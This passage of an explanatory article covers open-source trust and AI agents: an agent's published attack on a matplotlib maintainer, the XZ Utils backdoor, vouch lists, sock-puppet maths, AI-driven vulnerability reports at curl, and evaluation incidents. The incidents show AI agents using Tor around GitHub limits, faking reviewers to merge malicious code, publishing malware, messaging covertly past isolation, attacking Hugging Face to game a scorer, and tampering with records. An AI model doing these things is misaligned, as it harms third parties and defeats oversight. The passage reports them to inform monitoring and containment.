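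The agent complained that Shambaugh had judged the author instead of the code. He had, and matplotlib may sometimes lose a good fix because of the rule. But the rule is about accountability, and a correct patch doesn't make anyone accountable. OpenClaw runs on its users' own computers, so no company could switch the agent off, and Shambaugh had no way to find out whose computer it was on.

He asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they preferred. To prove ownership, the operator would have to send him a unique key and post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Only someone with access to the account could pass this test, but it doesn't reveal a name. When a known contributor's account starts behaving oddly, a maintainer could similarly ask the contributor to confirm a message through an address or website they have used for years.

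In a follow-up post, *Forensics and More Fallout*, Shambaugh also found that the account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours into that stretch. A person would have had to sleep, so this is strong evidence that a program was posting. It is weaker evidence about who decided on the attack, because the operator could have sent an instruction at any time. The time of day of each post is even weaker evidence, because the agent was often replying to other people and so followed their waking hours.

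The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. They said they had given the agent little guidance, usually telling it to answer comments on its own. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The agent had switched between models from several companies, so no single provider could see everything it did.

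In *The Operator Came Forward*, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without being told to, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. He couldn't check the operator's story, and the agent had kept running for six days after the attack. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account went quiet. But the operator remained anonymous and could start again under another name without anyone linking the two accounts.

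### XZ Utils and trust earned over two years

An account can do good work for years and still be dangerous. In January 2022, an account called JiaT75, using the name Jia Tan, began contributing to XZ Utils, a set of data-compression programs included in most versions of Linux. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) describes a campaign in which sock puppets supported the account while it built trust through substantial, legitimate-looking work, most of which is still in XZ Utils.

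Jia Tan eventually gained the authority to publish new versions and in early 2024 released two that contained a backdoor, a hidden way into the computers that installed them. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor that March while investigating why logins had become slightly slower. Most Linux users had not yet received the affected versions.

The Jia Tan account would have passed most of the checks in this section. It was old enough, it had an excellent history, and as far as anyone knows, the same person or group controlled it throughout. A valid signature on the malicious release would only have confirmed that it came from Jia Tan. But nobody knew who was behind the name, so nobody could be held accountable, and some of the account's supporters weren't separate people, so their support wasn't independent. Many honest volunteers also use pseudonyms, so a rule requiring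 legal names would exclude them too.

*Beneath the Mask* observes that nobody had tried to automate the search for similar behaviour in other projects. Automating it would be difficult because, until the attack, Jia Tan's work looked much like a generous volunteer's. A detector that flagged every newcomer who quickly took on more responsibility would also flag the volunteers overworked maintainers need.

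Appearing trustworthy by doing two years of skilled work takes an attacker a lot of effort, which has probably protected smaller projects for most of the history of open source. Coding agents may reduce that effort. An attacker could have agents contribute competent fixes to a hundred projects at once and wait to see which ones offer more authority.

Projects can limit what a trusted account can do alone. A good record is a fair reason to review someone's changes sooner, but projects can still require a second person to approve those changes and any releases. The backdoor also exploited weaknesses in how projects package and distribute releases, so reviewing pull requests alone might not have caught it.

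### Lists of vouched contributors

Some projects now keep a written record of whom they trust. Ghostty does this with *Vouch*, a tool built by Mitchell Hashimoto. According to the *Vouch* documentation, a project lists usernames in a text file, one per line, with a minus sign in front of anyone it has denounced. A maintainer can vouch for a contributor by writing "vouch" in a comment, and the software updates the file.

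When someone opens a pull request, Vouch looks up the author and can close the request automatically if nobody has vouched for them. A project can instead block only denounced users. Bots and people with write access pass automatically, so a bot with the proper label doesn't need the endorsement that a human newcomer does.

A vouch provides some accountability because a known person has decided that the contributor is worth the project's time. Each project decides what a maintainer must know about someone before vouching for them. Hashimoto describes the system as experimental.

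Vouch can also read other projects' lists, so someone who has proved reliable in one project can start contributing to another without a new introduction. Denunciations spread in the same way. Maintainers can record a reason in the file but don't have to, so if one misjudges a newcomer, several projects might shut her out without her learning why.

rosslazer, in *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, goes further by collecting these files from across GitHub and calculating a score for each user. Vouches from projects with many stars count for more. The next planned step is to let projects admit contributors automatically on the basis of this score. But as Cheng and colleagues describe, people buy fake stars, so an attacker could inflate the popularity of their own project and use it to vouch for their own accounts.

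Shared lists also increase the damage when someone takes over a trusted account. The file lists usernames, so whoever takes over an account has the owner's trusted status until a maintainer notices. Suppose each account has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being taken over in a given year. With 200 people on the list, the chance of at least one takeover that year is 18%. Importing nine other lists of the same size, with no overlap, raises it to 86%.

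Removing the stolen account may not be enough. If it belonged to a maintainer, the thief could have used it to vouch for new accounts. The project would then need to check the list's history, remove every name the stolen account had added, and warn the projects that import the list.

### What an endorsement is worth

An endorsement in a discussion thread is less formal than a vouch, but it can still influence a maintainer. Its value depends on how much more often people approve safe changes than harmful ones:

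odds of safety afterwards = odds before × (chance of approval if safe ÷ chance of approval if harmful)

Suppose an honest user who reads the code would approve 90% of safe changes and 30% of harmful ones. Approval is then three times as likely for a safe change, so one approval triples the odds that the change is safe. If two such users judge independently and both approve, the odds are multiplied by nine. For a maintainer who started at even odds, the chance that the change is safe rises from 50% to 90%.

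Sock puppets approve a change whether or not it is safe, so the likelihood ratio of each approval is 1 and the odds that the change is safe stay the same. Adding more sock puppets doesn't change the odds either, because their ratios multiply to 1. WorkOS's *An agent invented a reviewer to get its pull request merged* (2026) argues, about the second account at myNetwork, that counting approvals doesn't show whether they come from different people.

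The maintainer usually doesn't know which kind of supporter is involved. The table assumes a 50% chance that all the supporters are sock puppets of one operator and a 50% chance that they are all honest and independent.

| Unanimous approvals | Odds multiplied by, if all are honest | Odds multiplied by, if all may be sock puppets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 243 | 1.6 |
| 10 | about 59,000 | 1.3 |

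In the last column, ten approvals are weaker evidence that a change is safe than two approvals are. Ten honest people would all approve even a safe change only about a third of the time, so unanimous approval from ten strangers is a sign of sock puppets.

Endorsements can count against a change. Most small pull requests attract no outside supporters, but an attacker can supply their own. If unfamiliar accounts praised 2% of safe changes and 20% of harmful ones, this praise would cut the odds that a change is safe by a factor of ten. If a maintainer had thought the change 99% likely to be safe, that probability would fall to about 91%.

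This is hard on real users who write in because a bug affects them. They can help more by posting steps to reproduce the bug, which a maintainer can try without trusting the account.

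## How security teams handle vulnerability reports and agent logs

Security teams, too, want strangers who report a problem to include steps to reproduce it. Vulnerability reports describe flaws that an attacker could use, and AI has made the reports much easier to produce. When an AI agent misbehaves, a security team may also have to go through its logs, the records of what it did. Both jobs can involve more text than anyone has time to read, and skipping the wrong part may leave a flaw unfixed or a victim uninformed.

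### From report to release

Suppose someone writes privately to the calendar program's maintainers, claiming that a specially prepared calendar file can run an attacker's commands on any computer that opens it. A maintainer builds such a file and tries it. If the attack works, she judges the flaw's severity by how easily an attacker could use it and what they would gain. Somebody then writes a fix, and the project publishes it in a new release, which users must install to be protected. The project also publishes a warning, usually with a CVE number, a standard identifier for a publicly known vulnerability.

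Maintainers can't screen vulnerability reports as harshly as pull requests, because ignoring a genuine report leaves a flaw unrepaired that someone outside the project knows how to exploit. Closing a good pull request unread makes the program no worse than it was before.

### Why curl stopped paying for reports

The open-source project curl, which makes software for transferring data over the internet, used to pay people who found vulnerabilities in its code. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports it received in 2025 were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*.

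LWN describes several remedies that Stenberg tried. He required reporters to say whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned some of them, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

In January 2026 Stenberg announced that curl would stop paying for vulnerability reports. In the announcement, quoted in LWN's *Stenberg*, he complained that reporters tried to twist whatever they found into a critical vulnerability and argued hard for it, but rarely helped to improve curl. The scheme closed on 1 February. In March, curl went back to collecting reports through HackerOne, a vulnerability-reporting platform, but without paying for them.

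### Why better reports added to the work

By April the poor reports had stopped. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that 15–16% of reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities, the same as in 2024 or slightly more, and that more of the rest identified ordinary bugs. Almost all the reporters seemed to be using AI. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, when the rate had already more than doubled.

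Twice as many reports, with three times the share confirmed, means at least six times as many vulnerabilities to fix. The table shows how this affects the workload, using invented times of three hours to check a report and another ten to fix and announce a confirmed vulnerability.

| Reports received | Vulnerabilities confirmed | Hours of checking | Hours of fixing | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
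| 100 | 5 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| 100 | 15 | 300 | 150 | 450 |
| 200 | 30 | 600 | 300 | 900 |

Better reports add work even if the total number stays the same, because more of them describe real vulnerabilities that need fixing. They may also be quicker to check. If clear instructions cut the checking time to two hours per report, 100 reports with 15 real vulnerabilities would take 350 hours, the same as 100 poorer reports with five. Some saving is likely, since Stenberg had complained that some poor reports took a long time to debunk. But 200 good reports would take 700 hours, twice as long.

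The table leaves out ordinary bugs, which curl also has to fix. *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, one of Stenberg's weekly emails, mentions seven new security reports, one of which described a real vulnerability. Several recent reports had turned out to be about unclear documentation. He also wrote in April that the team was getting very detailed duplicate reports, which someone has to read closely to recognise as duplicates.

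Reports arrive unevenly. Two weeks later, in *[Daniel's week] April 24, 2026*, Stenberg noted several days without a report. According to Willison (2026), he wrote in late May that curl was getting more than one report a day on average, four to five times the 2024 rate. He was working more than ever before, and his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

If curl received one report a day and confirmed 15% of them, it would have about 55 vulnerabilities to announce in a year. In April, Stenberg estimated that the project might publish nearly 50 in 2026, which would be a record.

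Few of them would be emergencies. Curl has rated every vulnerability found in the last few years as low or medium severity, and it published its last high-severity one in October 2023 (also quoted by Willison). This is good for curl's users, but it doesn't save the team much checking, because someone has to examine a flaw to know how severe it is.

### Whether curl is typical

Curl's reports probably improved partly because it stopped paying for them, which removed the reason to send junk. But when Stenberg asked on social media whether other projects saw the same trends, people from 27 projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python, said they did. He calls the poll unscientific, and projects with nothing to report were less likely to answer. According to etn.se's *New problem*, the maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js also agreed with him in a LinkedIn discussion. Curl's decision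 to stop paying is unlikely to have improved reports at so many projects, so better AI tools are the likelier cause.

In March, Axios reported maintainers' complaints that autonomous agents were flooding them with vulnerability reports that lacked detail. The maintainers said OpenClaw had made this worse by letting almost anyone set up an agent to search for flaws and submit them. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. Some projects were now getting hundreds at once, and each report could take two to eight hours of a maintainer's unpaid time.

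At that rate, 100 reports would take 200 to 800 hours. A team with 20 hours a week would need 10 to 40 weeks, even if it did nothing else. Robinson added that many of the people submitting reports couldn't answer follow-up questions, so the maintainer has to investigate alone.

The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. Stenberg wrote his a few weeks later, about projects that are mostly large and well known. The quality of a report also depends on who runs the tool and how much they check the report before sending it. Smaller projects may still receive the kind of poor reports that curl used to get, and have fewer people to reject them.

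### How many AI-found flaws get fixed

Counts of flaws that AI has found are much easier to get than counts of flaws that people have fixed. Axios reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source code during early testing, but it did not report how many of them maintainers had fixed. By Robinson's estimate, just reviewing 500 reports would take 1,000 to 4,000 hours.

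Firefox may be the best case. Commenters on Stenberg's April post credit its developer, Mozilla, with removing 271 defects before a single release, after it got access to one of Anthropic's Mythos models. But Mozilla pays engineers to work on Firefox, and most open-source projects can't assign anyone to clear a backlog.

The backlog is dangerous because attackers can run the same tools. Stenberg suspects this is a good time for attackers, since they can find many of these flaws before projects have the people to fix them. Even after a fix comes out, users take time to install it.

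People disagree about how long this will last. A commenter from HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, thinks his project is clearing out old bugs, some more than ten years old, and will need fewer emergency releases afterwards. Stenberg mentions a similar suggestion that discoveries will level off within a few years, but points out that developers keep adding new flaws as they fix bugs and build features. New flaws could also appear faster if agents write more of the new code.

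### How AISI noticed its agents

A vulnerability report gives reviewers a claim to check, but an agent's log may contain thousands of routine actions and no indication of where to look.

AISI discovered the attack on the myNetwork project through its general security monitoring, not by watching its test. On the morning of 28 July, the monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious pull request. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the affected machines.

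The response was quick, but the agent had already spent 34 hours trying to get its code merged, according to The Hacker News, a security news site. Detection also depended partly on luck, because an agent that reached GitHub through an ordinary connection might not have set off the alert.

Stevens (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, points out that each step looked legitimate by itself, since people routinely open accounts, send emails and submit pull requests. He recommends software that learns what is normal for each user and machine and flags departures from it. His employer, Darktrace, sells such software. His description of the problem is still right, but normal behavior is hard to define on a machine meant to run simulated attacks.

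### Searching 122 runs

AISI then checked whether anything else had gone wrong. It scanned the transcripts of all 122 runs automatically, and experts read the material by hand. AISI's public summary doesn't include the number of messages, but *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, Chaos Labs' commentary on the incident, gives it as 212,840. Mitchell (2026), in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, reports more than 212,000. At one minute per message, one person would need about 3,500 hours, or 89 working weeks, to read them all.

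The search uncovered activity that the Tor alert alone did not explain. In a separate run, an agent had created 145 repositories containing a malicious installer and deliberately published a password-like token for its GitHub account. Agents in three other runs found and used the token, according to The Hacker News. The installer also ran inside at least 53 containers belonging to Dependabot, GitHub's service for updating a project's dependencies. GitHub expects untrusted code to run in these containers, and AISI found no sign that the installer escaped them.

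AISI used these findings to identify whom to notify. It worked with GitHub to inform the users the agents had contacted, and it notified other affected parties directly. Without the logs, someone who received a message from one of the agents might never have learned where it came from.

AISI has since searched older evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time. iTnews and The Hacker News both report that the search covered around 40,000 transcripts and nearly four million messages. At one minute per message, one person would need more than 30 working years to read them. The transcripts average about 100 messages, compared with more than 1,700 per run in July, so most of the older evaluations must have been much shorter. A search on this scale depends on automated scanning, which may miss misbehaviour that nobody thought to look for.

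### What METR could read

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had an even harder job. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI system must turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

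For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged in about five days, and around 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

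OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a sample can show how the attack worked, but it is a poor guide to what the other agents were doing. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts that matched a search for the message board's location, including some from the first set.

To check how complete their transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. Many transcripts had missing parts, however, so they believe they saw a bit over 90% of it. A random sample can estimate overall coverage well but still miss rare events. If one message in a thousand came from an agent missing from the data, a sample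 of 100 would include one of those messages less than 10% of the time.

The investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

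The AI analysts also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were studying. For example, one attacker had used stolen credentials to open a malicious pull request in a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding commit message, and the AI analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked to look again, replied that the first analyst might have overstated the problem because other agents had approved the change. The investigators found no case of an analyst lying but couldn't rule it out, particularly because GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack.

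### What the investigators could not establish

The investigators could reconstruct the order of events and a likely motive. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. An estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible to solve as intended, which encouraged agents to look for ways to cheat. AISI had a similar problem in some of its runs, so checking that a task is solvable before starting seems an easy precaution.

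The investigators found only small-scale tampering with the records but could not rule out better-hidden cases. They don't know why a large fraction of the agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. Their agreement with OpenAI also left out several questions, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

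Logs alone are weak evidence of why an agent did something, since an explanation in its reasoning may not be what caused the action. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour. METR couldn't do this for the Hugging Face incident because about 95% of the attacking agents used an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated afterward.

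AISI was better placed because it could still run Mythos 5. Its first analysis had relied on summaries of the model's reasoning, but Järviniemi and colleagues later got the unredacted transcripts and full reasoning under an agreement with Anthropic. By changing what the model knew and replaying the attack, they could test an explanation that they could not have confirmed from a transcript alone. They are also giving METR access for a separate review.

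### Stopping an action before it happens

Even a perfect log review comes after the first harmful action, and a delay of an hour can be too long. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found three incidents involving real organisations. In one, Mythos 5 had published malware to PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, and 15 real systems ran it within an hour, according to The Hacker News. A response as fast as AISI's could still have come too late for those systems.

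*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a paper on containing evaluations of such agents, recommends keeping network records and transcripts detailed enough to spot a violation promptly during a run. It also warns that an agent may not be able to tell a simulated target from a real one if nothing enforces the difference.

AISI also wants a second model to check each action before the agent carries it out. It admits that this is difficult in a cybersecurity test, where permitted and forbidden actions both look like attacks. If half of the 212,840 messages were proposed actions, a monitor that wrongly blocked 1% of them would have interrupted the runs more than 1,000 times, or almost nine times per run. Requiring people to approve each blocked action would create another review queue.

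The agent's excuses may also mislead the second model. Järviniemi and colleagues say that Anthropic's monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in Anthropic's own incident. A monitor that judged the agent's actions without reading its excuses would avoid this problem but have less information.

Restricting the network is simpler, since it doesn't require anyone to judge what an agent intends. Willison was surprised that AISI had run these agents with no network restrictions, and thought that this and the disabled filters made the attacks on real targets entirely unsurprising. AISI had planned to limit agents to approved websites, but had delayed the work since April while it built harder tests. The list of approved sites would have to be strict to prevent a repeat. An agent may need GitHub to download its tools, but if it can also log in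 and post there, it can still send a stranger a pull request.
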